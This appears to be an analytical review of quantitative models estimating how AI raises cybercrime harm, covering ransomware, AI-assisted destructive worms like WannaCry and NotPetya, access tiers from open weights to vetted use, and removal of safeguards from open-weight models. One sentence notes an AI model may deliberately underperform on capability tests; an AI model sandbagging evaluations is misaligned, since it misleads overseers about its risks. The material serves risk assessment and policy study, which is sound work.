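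Estimated harm fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, partly because the simulated experts thought current AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. It also fell because the experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline range for a quantity is 1 to 40 with a most likely value of 10, and a simulated expert keeps the 10 but narrows the range to 6 to 14. The mean drops from 13.5 to 10, although the best guess hasn't changed. If this happened to all four factors, estimated harm would fall by 70%. The same effect may have reduced the estimates in the scenarios where estimated harm rose.

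### Do the tests predict real attacks?

The tests are a poor match for some parts of an attack. Neither covers social engineering (manipulating people), yet the largest uplift was for phishing, which depends on it. For ransom negotiations, the team used Cybench partly because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an attacker could encrypt the victim's files. Several human experts said they found it hard to infer anything about negotiation from such a test.

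Translating a score into a level of ability also involves a large approximation. The OpenAI agent had three tries at each BountyBench task and solved five, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, so the team treated the agent as able to solve all 14, although it had solved only two of them and three much harder tasks. The estimates for current AI therefore describe a hypothetical system with different abilities from the real one.

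The tests also have a ceiling, because once models master both, their scores will no longer distinguish a system that can only just complete the hardest task from a far more capable one. The team chose the tests because the best models were still far from perfect scores, but Cybench scores rose from about 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 within 2025. The much stronger Claude Mythos Preview followed in 2026, so the column for late 2025 no longer describes the best AI. The $555 million estimate is for the top of the scale, and harm could exceed it.

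Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise this kind of test more generally. An AI model may deliberately underperform on it, and a fixed set of tasks can't show what a person could achieve by working with the model over time. They would measure uplift directly, as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. Because such trials are slow, they propose using the results to fit a regression that predicts the uplift $U$ from benchmark scores $BM_1$ to $BM_n$:

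$$U \sim \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

Evaluators could then predict the uplift from a new model as soon as they had its scores. They would run new trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. Trial data would replace expert opinion about what a score means, which would be a clear improvement if enough trials existed.

There are currently too few trials to estimate how well benchmark scores predict uplift. A trial of one model on one task gives a single value of $U$, and a regression on ten benchmarks needs more than ten such values. Trials like the one with biology novices are expensive. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them predicts uplift. The trial with novices suggests that high scores don't guarantee uplift.

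Uplift is also infinite for people who can't do a task at all without AI, because it is calculated by dividing by their unaided score of zero. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat this as a warning that the AI has given someone a new capability. But a regression can't use an infinite value, so the method would be weakest for the newcomers whom wider access brings in. The method also predicts only how well people perform, so an estimate of harm would still need separate evidence on how many of them would attack.

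### Defenders and rare disasters

None of the nine models includes defenders' use of AI. The team left it out because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster, though it says the models could include it. BountyBench would provide an indicator for this, since it tests whether an AI can repair software flaws as well as find them, but the team used only the scores for finding them.

In the ransomware example, defenders could bring annual harm back to $104 million by cutting the chance of a successful attack from 10.4% to 4.4% if attackers have the AI of late 2025, or from 13.2% to 2.5% if they have AI that has mastered the tests. Defenders wouldn't need to improve at every phase, because halving the attacker's chance at any one phase halves the harm. But better tools for finding and repairing flaws help only if companies install the repairs, and one source the team used suggests about 10% of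 devices may still lack a repair four months after its release.

The models are also a poor guide to catastrophes. They measure harm in dollars, and the experts gave ranges for average damage but did not separately estimate the chance of an extreme event. Even in the sabotage scenarios, the attackers limit the damage to avoid full-scale retaliation. An attacker without that restraint, or a destructive worm that spreads beyond its intended target, could cause damage far above these averages.

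## A model of AI-assisted destructive computer worms

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself between machines, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. In 2017, two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, locked or destroyed data on hundreds of thousands of computers, and they may be the most expensive cyberattacks so far. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate what would happen if AI let many more people build worms like these. If AI enabled a quarter of professional hackers working alone to develop the most powerful kind of exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

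### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Halstead and Righetti attribute WannaCry to North Korea, which apparently wanted ransom money, and NotPetya to Russia, which wanted to damage Ukraine. WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher found a way to switch it off. NotPetya infected roughly 670,000 computers, three quarters of them in Ukraine.

The most careful estimate for NotPetya comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses that eight firms outside Ukraine had reported, then compared companies in those firms' supply chains with similar companies elsewhere. They estimated a total of $9.1 billion, four fifths of it in the supply chains. Including governments and Ukrainian firms raises the total to about $17 billion. But some of the lost revenue wasn't a loss to society, because customers bought from someone else or bought later.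 A much rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

They found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost. Extrapolating from the costs to England's health service gives about $1 billion. Assuming each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection gives $4 billion, which is probably too high because WannaCry did less damage to each machine.

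### The obstacle that AI could remove

Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017. WannaCry followed within a month and NotPetya in June. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite" for exploits like these, which work without any action by the victim, give the attacker a high degree of control, and affect more than 10 million systems. Brokers pay millions of dollars for one such exploit.

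In a dataset of 17 major worm attacks between 1998 and 2023, only WannaCry and NotPetya came after 2008. Because both followed so soon after the leak, Halstead and Righetti infer that getting the exploit is harder than all the other work of building a worm combined. AI assistance is therefore a particular concern with worms. Sabotaging a power grid takes a much wider range of skills, so AI would have to improve at more things before it helped much.

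AI might also make elite exploits unnecessary. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers said they had built a prototype AI worm that spread across a test network without human help (The Star, *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI*, 2026). The worm can adapt to different weaknesses instead of relying on one. Halstead and Righetti's model leaves out adaptive worms, so their estimate could miss a danger that arrives before AI can develop elite exploits.

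### Who is willing and who is able

For each of five classes of attacker, the model multiplies two probabilities. One is the chance that a member of the class is able to launch a destructive worm, and the other is the chance that at least one member would want to within a year. If $p_i$ is the product for class $i$, then

$$P(\text{attack}) = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

Multiplying this by the damage gives the expected harm from the first major attack. Halstead and Righetti stop at the first attack because it could either prompt better security or inspire imitators. The model therefore doesn't estimate how many extra attacks AI would cause. The closest evidence is that between 1998 and 2005, when worms were easier to make, hobbyists and lone professionals released a worm with a destructive aim every 0.7 to 1.5 years.

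The table gives Halstead and Righetti's own estimates without further progress in AI, with their ranges in brackets.

| Attackers (estimated number) | At least one is willing | Able to develop the exploit | Able to do the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hobbyists (about 1 million) | 99% [98–100%] | about 0% | 1% [0.1–2%] |
| Lone professionals (10,000–100,000) | 85% [70–100%] | 0.1% | 8% [1–20%] |
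| Criminal and terrorist groups (100–1,000) | 4% [2–5%] | 6% [1–10%] | 33% [5–60%] |
| States such as North Korea and Iran (10–50) | 4% [2–5%] | 33% [5–60%] | about 100% |
| The most capable states (about 5) | 3% [1–5%] | 95% [90–100%] | about 100% |

Individuals are willing to launch a destructive worm but lack the ability, while the most capable states have strong reasons to hold back. The model's central values imply a 4.2% chance of an attack per year, with nearly all of the risk coming from states.

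Suppose AI enables 25% of lone professionals to develop the exploit and changes nothing else. Their chance of an attack becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%. If AI also does the rest of the work, it becomes 25% × 85%, or 21%. At an average of $39 billion per attack (a figure derived below), AI adds about $0.6 billion a year in the first case and $8 billion in the second. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether an AI that can write elite exploits can also write the rest of a worm. Halstead and Righetti think it probably could, since both tasks draw on general coding ability.

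The multiplication treats each class as if it contained one potential attacker. This fits poorly if a quarter of lone professionals are able to attack and the rest aren't. If ten of them were willing and each had a 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one could attack would be 94%. A 99% chance of at least one willing hobbyist could mean that about five are willing each year, but 500 would give almost the same percentage. Halstead and Righetti write that a separate parameter for the number of actors might have been better. Without one, giving more people the AI hardly changes the estimate once at least one willing attacker is nearly certain.

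### What the survey respondents thought

Halstead and Righetti also ran a survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Thirteen superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts answered its first wave in mid-2025. These are their medians for 2026:

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, no further AI progress | about 12% | 5% |
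| The same, if AI helps a quarter of lone professionals develop elite exploits | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all destructive worms, no further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with AI's help | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Experts and superforecasters roughly agree that AI would multiply the risk by three to five, but they agree much less about who would attack. In a second wave, which only four experts answered, the median expert put the chance that at least one criminal or terrorist group would be willing to attack at 60%, and the median superforecaster put it at 90%. The paper's own estimate was 4%. For states such as North Korea and Iran, the median was 57% among experts and 18% among superforecasters.

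Even without further AI progress, the model gives a 38% annual chance of an attack using the experts' medians and 26% using the superforecasters'. Both are higher than the historical rate of about 12% a year, based on two attacks in the 17 years from 2009 to 2025. The respondents may have overestimated willingness to attack, although medians from so few people are unreliable.

### Why a few very large attacks dominate

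To estimate how bad a worm could be, Halstead and Righetti imagined worse versions of the 2017 attacks. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before a researcher stopped it. Six more hours at that rate would have led to 8 million infections and $66 billion in damage, and thirteen hours would have led to $3.9 trillion in damage. They rejected the highest figures because defenders would have disconnected machines and the worm would have run short of new targets. A company that has already shut down also loses little from further infections.

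Other methods also give widely different estimates. If NotPetya had cost the world the same share of GDP as it reportedly cost Ukraine, the damage would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's computers, as a Ukrainian official claimed it did in his country, replacing them would have cost $25 billion according to Halstead and Righetti, though their inputs of 100 million computers at $500 each give $50 billion. Their upper bound comes from scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's, in which a worm encrypts 30 million to 73 million computers and costs $85 billion to $193 billion.

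The calculations use damages of $1 billion to $150 billion per attack, although the same publication elsewhere puts the minimum at $10 billion. If damage is lognormally distributed and 90% of attacks fall within the wider range, the median attack costs $12 billion and the average attack $39 billion. Only 8% of attacks cost more than $100 billion, but they account for over half of the expected harm. Raising the minimum to $10 billion more than triples the median but increases the average by only 40%, because the average depends mostly on the top of the range. The published increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year appears to summarise medians, so the mean increase is probably larger.

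The survey totals depend even more on extreme events. Without further AI progress, the median expert gave a 20% chance that worms would cause $100 million to $1 billion in damage in 2026, and a 0.095% chance that they would cause $1 trillion to $10 trillion. The larger loss is 210 times less likely but 10,000 times as costly, so it adds nearly 50 times as much to expected damage. Few people can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance, yet that difference would change the expert's total by billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti find the survey's baseline totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average.

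The historical average is a weak check, though. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $650 million a year over 17 years, and NotPetya accounts for more than 90% of that. A single $100 billion attack in the same period would have made the average ten times as high. Under the distribution above, there is an 84% chance that two attacks would both cost less than $100 billion. A record of two attacks will therefore usually omit the most expensive kind, and its average is more likely to be too low than too high. This assumes that $100 billion attacks are possible, which we can't confirm from the record.

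Even the frequency is very uncertain. Two attacks in 17 years are consistent with anything from one every three years to one every 48 years (a 90% interval). The two also weren't independent, since both used tools from the same leak. Counting them as one event widens the interval to between one every four years and one every 330 years.

### Patching and access

Microsoft had released a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, a month before the leak. Both worms therefore relied heavily on computers whose owners hadn't installed it. AI could help attackers find flaws that have no patch yet, but it could also help defenders find and repair them first. Halstead and Righetti leave this benefit to defenders out of their calculation of AI's added harm and discuss it separately.

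Halstead and Righetti expect AI to speed up the writing of patches much more than their installation. In data from 2008 to 2014, it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. For widely used software today, they think 90% of installations happen within two weeks to three months. They expect the risk to rise during that period after a capable model is released. After 6 to 12 months, defenders could start to benefit as software that AI has checked before release replaces older versions. In the long term, AI could either raise or lower the risk.

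If one new AI model each year raised the risk, and did so for only three months, applying the higher risk to the whole year would overstate the added harm by up to a factor of four. If a more capable model came out every three months, the risk might stay higher all year, and the annual figure could be about right.

The main estimates assume that the AI has open weights and never refuses, so every class of attacker can use it. Respondents also considered two alternatives. In one, the model stays closed, with safeguards against misuse. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted bug-hunting organisations get an unrestricted version four months before its weights become public. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought each alternative would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. Many expected safeguards to stop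 mainly hobbyists and lone professionals, and some doubted that four months would be long enough to repair so many flaws.

The condition may soon be met. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so twice in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti couldn't rule out that an open-weight version of Mythos without safeguards would meet their condition. The median superforecaster had expected this around 2029 or 2030, and the median expert a couple of years later. But expert teams with large amounts of computing power produced the Mythos results, and a lone hacker might have much less success with the model.

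### Can attacks by states stand in for attacks by others?

Halstead and Righetti use the 2017 attacks by North Korea and Russia to judge what an elite exploit makes possible and how much damage could follow, not to infer what motivates individuals. They infer that from the worms of 1998 to 2005, many of which came from hobbyists or lone professionals who apparently wanted to cause disruption or show off their skill.

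Those early worms are an imperfect guide to who would release a destructive one today. Only two of the 15 major worms before 2009 damaged data. The early worms also took much less work to write. ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers in 2000, took roughly two person-weeks, while the scenario with AI requires three months of full-time effort. If people give up at the rate in Righetti's model of lone attackers, only about 15% of those who would spend two weeks on a worm would spend three months. With up to a million hobbyists, that could still leave several people who would.

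A more direct objection is that the leak gave everyone the same exploits, but only states used them to launch a major destructive worm. Even North Korea's team made many errors in WannaCry's code. This suggests that the rest of the work was too hard for individuals, or that fewer of them were willing than Halstead and Righetti assume. They reply that outsiders had only about three months before patching made the exploits much less useful, so the episode doesn't show what individuals could do in a year.

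The absence of such attacks is also only weak evidence against the estimate for lone professionals. If that class has an 8% chance of being able to finish a worm and an 85% chance of including someone willing, there is a 93% chance of no attack even over a full year. The episode is, however, evidence against the idea that an exploit is all an individual needs. One other worm that used the leaked tools, EternalRocks, was about as complex as WannaCry but carried no destructive code. This example is inconclusive because nobody knows how skilled its developer was.

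The 2017 costs, which came from attacks by states, could also be too high or too low for an attack by an individual. Russia got NotPetya into Ukrainian companies by compromising accounting software that 80% of the country's firms used, which a lone hacker with an exploit might not manage. But Russia was trying to confine the damage to Ukraine, and a large part of the cost elsewhere may have been accidental. Someone who wanted to harm as many computers as possible would have no reason to confine the damage, and a less skilled attacker might be unable to.

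Criminal groups, by contrast, have often had the ability to launch a destructive worm but held back. The group behind the Conficker worm of 2008 infected about 10 million computers but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of one gang after their attack on a US fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. These cases support a low estimate for groups that want money, but they are weak evidence about terrorist groups, which may not care about prosecution. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major destructive worm, and Halstead and Righetti aren't sure that any had the ability when worms were easier to make.

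If AI gave these groups everything they lacked, the model's probability of an attack would equal the probability that at least one group was willing to attack. If each attack caused $39 billion in damage, the authors' 4% estimate of that probability would imply expected damage of $1.6 billion a year, and the superforecasters' 90% estimate would imply $35 billion.

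## The same AI model under five kinds of access

The main estimates for lone attackers, ransomware gangs and computer worms all assume attackers have full use of a capable AI. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues instead hold the AI fixed, at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, and vary who can use it. They estimate that open weights would add $135.8 billion a year to the world's cybercrime losses, while access limited to vetted customers would add $0.32 billion. This 400-fold gap comes from multipliers they chose themselves, without citing a source.

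| Access | Multiplier, from low-skilled to state-level attackers | Added harm per year | If ordinary cybercrime costs $100 billion or $1 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open weights | 2.0 for all | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion or $271.6 billion |
| Public | 1.0 for all | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
| Filtered | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion or $78.7 billion |
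| Vetted | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion or $0.63 billion |
| Internal | about 0 | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

Filtered access is public access with safeguards that block harmful requests, and vetted access adds identity checks and monitoring. Most developers that offer a frontier model to the public filter it, so filtered access is often the realistic alternative to open weights. Comparing open weights with filtered access gives a ratio of about 3.5 rather than 2.

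Anterola and colleagues wanted a common unit for comparing AI developers' safety policies, which describe dangerous capabilities in very different words. They call their numbers a first calibration and advise against using them to decide whether to release a model.

### From ordinary cybercrime to added harm

As in SaferAI's cyberattack models, the expected harm from each kind of attack, $E[H_j]$, is the number of attempts a year ($N_j$) times the chance that an attempt succeeds ($P_j$) times the damage per success ($h_j$).

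Anterola and colleagues divide an estimated $500 billion in annual cybercrime costs among ten kinds of attack, then assume that AI adds attempts. The added harm from each kind is $q_j \times N_j \times P_j^{AI} \times h_j$, where $q_j$ is the number of extra attempts as a share of existing ones, $N_j$ is the number of existing attempts, $P_j^{AI}$ is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, and $h_j$ is the harm from each success. The next table shows the calculation for public access, with the four most advanced kinds of attack combined in one row.

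| Kind of attack | Existing harm | Extra attempts | Success rate, existing → extra attempts | Added harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing and account takeover | $80 billion | 20% | 10% → 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | $40 billion | 15% | 10% → 12% | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | $85 billion | 15% | 17% → 20% | $15.0 billion |
| Ransomware against small and medium firms | $55 billion | 10% | 20% → 30% | $8.25 billion |
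| Enterprise ransomware | $100 billion | 10% | 50% → 60% | $12.0 billion |
| Enterprise data theft | $50 billion | 10% | 50% → 60% | $6.0 billion |
| Elite attacks | $90 billion | 2–5% | 10–20% → 0.1–1% | $0.25 billion |

For example, the model assumes 50,000 enterprise ransomware attempts a year. Half succeed, and each success costs $4 million, for a total of $100 billion. AI adds 5,000 attempts, of which 3,000 succeed and cost another $12 billion.

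The first four rows make up $49.65 billion of the $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues point out that common crime dominates because of their own modelling choice. They picked the inputs so that the ten kinds would add up to $500 billion.

The estimate mostly covers ordinary crime and is a poor guide to catastrophes. Elite attacks include disruption of critical infrastructure and "strategic national-scale compromise". With public access, AI adds only about $10 million a year for these two together. The figure is low because of the assumption that nearly all newcomers to elite attacks fail. If they succeeded as often as existing elite attackers, the last row would rise from $0.25 billion to $3.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti estimated $1 billion to $10 billion a year for destructive worms alone.

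On the other hand, the estimate of existing harm from elite attacks looks too high. The inputs imply 1.2 successful national-scale compromises a year at $10 billion each, so an attack as costly as NotPetya would happen more than once a year.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates, which range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. It builds its own estimate from three parts: $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for organisations, and $100 billion in spending on prevention. Its 90% interval for the total is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

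For organisations, they used a UK government survey of 2,180 businesses. In the past year 43% had suffered a breach or attack, 16% of those had a harmful outcome, and the worst incident cost £8,260 on average. That comes to about $726 per business. They multiplied this by 3 to allow for other incidents, by the 1.4 million UK businesses with employees, by 1.8 to include government, and by 32 to scale from the UK economy to the world's. The result was just under $180 billion, which they rounded up. The factor of 3 is a guess. They estimated that a business with any breach has about 20 attacks a year, so the factor would be 20 if every attack cost as much as the worst one.

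For individuals, they used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six types of cybercrime. They adjusted this for inflation, scaled it up to the world and divided it by the six types' share of all cybercrime against individuals. Their formula uses 30% for that share, but their table lists 14% for 2024. With 14%, individual losses would be about $445 billion and the total nearly $750 billion, which would make every figure for the five kinds of access about 50% higher.

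Anterola and colleagues make an error in the other direction by distributing the whole $500 billion as damage from successful attacks, although $100 billion of it is what people spend to avoid them. Excluding that $100 billion would lower every figure by a fifth, unless fear of AI attacks made organisations spend more on prevention. Anterola and colleagues also treat the $500 billion as the cost of cybercrime without AI, although Lukosiute and colleagues note that law enforcement agencies had already seen cases of AI-enabled fraud.

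Uncertainty in the baseline makes the forecast very hard to check. Public access would add 14% to the cost of cybercrime and open weights 27%, but the baseline's upper bound is ten times its lower bound. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that damage totals are too incomplete to directly show increases due to AI. They suggest watching for other signs, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums.

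### The 32-step test

The 60% success rate for enterprise attacks comes from The Last Ones, a test built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the AI has to extract sensitive data from a protected database and can use up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) in one run.

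Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

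With only ten runs, the 95% interval around 6 out of 10 is wide, from 26% to 88%. This has little effect on the total, which would be $58 billion at the bottom of that range and $76 billion at the top. Even a model that never finishes the test would add $49.9 billion with public access, because the estimated harm from the four kinds of common crime doesn't depend on the test result. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that completed fewer than two steps on average, would therefore add as much harm as Claude Opus 4.6.

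That makes $135.8 billion a misleading estimate of the harm one new open-weight release would add. If open-weight models already in circulation give phishers and fraudsters the same help, a release at the level of Mythos Preview can't add that harm again. Open weights would add $36.5 billion if only enterprise and elite attacks are counted. The true figure could lie between the two, since a better AI model may also be more useful for common crime, but the model behind these estimates can't represent this.

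The 60% is also a doubtful estimate of success against real companies. The AI starts the test with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, partly because AI models may soon master tests without them. Attackers could also do better than the test indicates if they spend more on computing. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau.

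### Is the success rate 60% or 8.4%?

Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate a second way, by multiplying the chances of getting through each phase of an attack. They take those chances from SaferAI's ransomware scenario. This gives 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result. They describe the two numbers as estimates of the same quantity and leave the difference as an open question.

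Much of the difference is probably because the two numbers measure different things. The borrowed values are SaferAI's estimates for gangs without AI, so their product is weak evidence about Mythos Preview. They also include the step of getting into the network, which the test leaves out. If attackers get in 60% of the time, as SaferAI assumed, and then succeed at the test's rate of 60%, their overall chance of success is 36%.

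Using 8.4% for the extra enterprise attacks would lower the public-access total from $67.9 billion to $52.4 billion. The effect could be much larger in the opposite direction, because the added harm depends on how the new success rate compares with the old one:

$$\text{added harm} = q \times \text{existing harm} \times \frac{P^{AI}}{P}$$

The 50% success rate for existing gangs is also an assumption, and a high one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* puts the baseline chance of success for ransomware against smaller firms at 6.4%. Suppose existing gangs succeed 8.4% of the time, AI-assisted newcomers succeed 60% of the time, and existing enterprise ransomware still costs $100 billion. The extra attempts would then cause $71 billion in harm instead of $12 billion. The estimated harm from AI therefore rises if we underestimate the success rate of existing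 gangs and falls if we underestimate that of AI-assisted newcomers.

### Existing attackers would use the AI too

The table of added harm counts only extra attempts. It leaves the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts at enterprise ransomware at 50%, although the gangs behind them could use the same AI as the newcomers. The general formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* allows for both changes:

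$$\Delta E[H_j] = N_j^{AI} P_j^{AI} h_j^{AI} - N_j P_j h_j$$

With 55,000 attempts, a 60% success rate and the same $4 million per success, enterprise ransomware costs $132 billion. The added harm is $32 billion, nearly three times the $12 billion in the table.

The same correction applies to the other five kinds of common and enterprise attack. If all existing non-elite attackers reached the newcomers' success rates, the total for public access would rise from $67.9 billion to about $164 billion. If half of them did, it would rise to about $116 billion. The calculation keeps elite attackers at their old rates because they have no reason to adopt a tool that makes them fail more often.

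If the other inputs are right, the published total probably understates the harm because it leaves out existing attackers. A model that attracts thousands of new attackers would probably help some of the existing ones too, though it's unlikely that all of them would switch to AI within a year, and some may gain less from it than newcomers do.

Anterola and colleagues identify another reason the total may be too low. They assume AI increases the number of attempts by at most 20%, which is reasonable if people still have to run each attack. But an AI that works on its own could let one person launch far more attempts than any human team. The number of attacks would then depend more on computing budgets than on the number of criminals.

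### What goes into the multipliers

For each combination of access and attack, the exposure multiplier has five parts:

$$\text{multiplier} = (A \times C \times T \times D) + L$$

$A$ is how easily the relevant attackers can get access. $C$ is how much of the model's capability they retain once safeguards apply, $T$ is how much work they can get through, and $D$ is the chance that nobody detects them. $L$ covers leakage, such as theft of the weights or misuse by an insider. It is outside the product because a thief bypasses all the other controls.

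For vetted access, $A$ runs from 0.01 for low-skilled attackers, who rarely pass identity checks, to nearly 1 for state-level attackers, who can pose as legitimate customers. The multipliers run from 0.001 to 0.09, so if leakage is negligible, the product of the other three factors must be about 0.1 at every attacker level. Vetting also changes who causes the harm, with enterprise ransomware and data theft accounting for about half of the total, compared with about a quarter with public access.

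By contrast, the multipliers for filtered access fall as attacker skill rises, from 0.60 for low-skilled attackers to 0.45 for state-level ones. This is surprising because skilled attackers should be better at getting around filters. A possible justification is that requests for help with an advanced intrusion are easier to recognise than requests for a phishing email, which look much like ordinary office work.

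Open weights get a multiplier of 2.0 for every kind of attacker because users can copy the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and build it into automated tools. Anterola and colleagues don't say how much each of these contributes. Raising four factors by 19% each from their public-access values would double their product, and raising them by 50% each would multiply it by about five. For enterprise attacks, a higher success rate can't explain the whole doubling because it can rise only from 60% to 100%, so some of the increase must come from more attempts.

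A single multiplier for all attackers is also implausible. Amateurs may find a very large model too expensive to run, and someone who only wants phishing emails gains little from being able to retrain the model. If open weights caused no more harm than public access for the four kinds of common crime but doubled the harm from the rest, the total would be about $86 billion.

The estimate for internal use depends on excellent security. If thieves stole the weights and published them, harm would rise to the open-weight rate of $135.8 billion a year. Expected harm therefore stays below $10 million only if the chance of this happening is less than about 1 in 13,600 a year. For vetted access, a 1 in 420 chance of the same event would account for the entire $0.32 billion, even if no customer misused the AI. Theft by a state that kept the weights to itself would matter much less in this forecasting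 model, because elite attacks add so little harm.

Anterola and colleagues compare the results with $1 billion, the amount of damage that defines a catastrophic risk in California and New York law. Exposure would have to fall to 1.5% of its level under public access to get below $1 billion. Vetted access brings it to about 0.5%, so it would exceed $1 billion if the multipliers for vetted access were about three times too low. The comparison is loose because California's limit applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of mostly small crimes.

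### What a capable user can extract

The five cases hold capability fixed so that they are easy to compare, but releasing the weights can itself change what the model can do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced user could extract through further training, and a closed model as its developer deploys it, with safeguards and monitoring in place. An open-weight model would therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability.

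To apply the harm model to open weights, someone therefore has to measure $C$ instead of assuming it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retrain or edit the model before release, as an attacker would, to bring out its most dangerous abilities. If such training raised the success rate on the 32-step test from 60% to 90%, for example, harm from enterprise attacks would rise by half before counting any extra attempts. A test before release can still miss abilities that users bring out later with better methods.

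Tse and colleagues divide users into four groups, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They expect the risk from the largest open-weight models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and retraining such models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. But a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified version, after which amateurs no longer need the skill to remove them themselves.

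They also want evaluators to compare an open-weight release with the tools already available, since a model that repeats existing capabilities adds little risk. This supports counting less than the full $135.8 billion against a new release, though the small increases in risk from successive releases still add up.

Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open-weight models, so it has an interest in rules that allow their release. The kind of access can change over a model's life, as it did with Z.AI's GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after safety evaluations. Each stage's annual harm figure applies only while that stage lasts, and the open-weight stage never ends because nobody can withdraw the weights.

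### How much could defensive AI offset?

The main estimates assume that AI gives defenders no help. Anterola and colleagues test this assumption by supposing that defensive AI prevents some of the added harm from the four kinds of common crime.

| Share of added common crime prevented | Added harm with public access |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | $67.9 billion |
| 25% | $55.5 billion |
| 50% | $43.1 billion |
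| 75% | $30.7 billion |
| 100% | $18.25 billion |

They apply the reduction only to common crime because they judge, without measuring it, that defensive AI is most mature there, partly because large technology companies can see patterns across many attacks.

They are most confident that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. The added harm would still exceed $1 billion if defensive AI prevented all of the added common crime, if ordinary cybercrime cost only $100 billion, or if only 8.4% of the extra enterprise attacks succeeded. If all three were true, it would fall to about $0.55 billion.

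Defensive AI could also prevent crime that would have happened anyway, but the table doesn't count this benefit. To cancel the added harm, defensive AI would have to reduce the existing $500 billion by 27% with open weights, 14% with public access, 8% with filtered access and 0.06% with vetted access. Vetted access therefore looks especially good if the vetting works, because even a slight benefit to defenders would outweigh the added harm.

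The size of that benefit depends on which defenders have access. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own systems without relying on a few companies. They accept that the net risk falls only if defenders improve faster than attackers. With vetted access, a small hospital may never get an account, but it still benefits if its software suppliers use theirs to find and fix flaws.

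## How quickly open models catch up

The estimate that open weights would add $135.8 billion a year to cybercrime losses applies only once somebody releases the weights of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Less than five months later, the Chinese developer Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building software exploits. The evidence that open models can match Mythos Preview at long attacks is weaker.

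### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. To measure it, evaluators run the same tests on open and closed models, find the earliest closed model that does about as well as a given open one, and count the months between their release dates.

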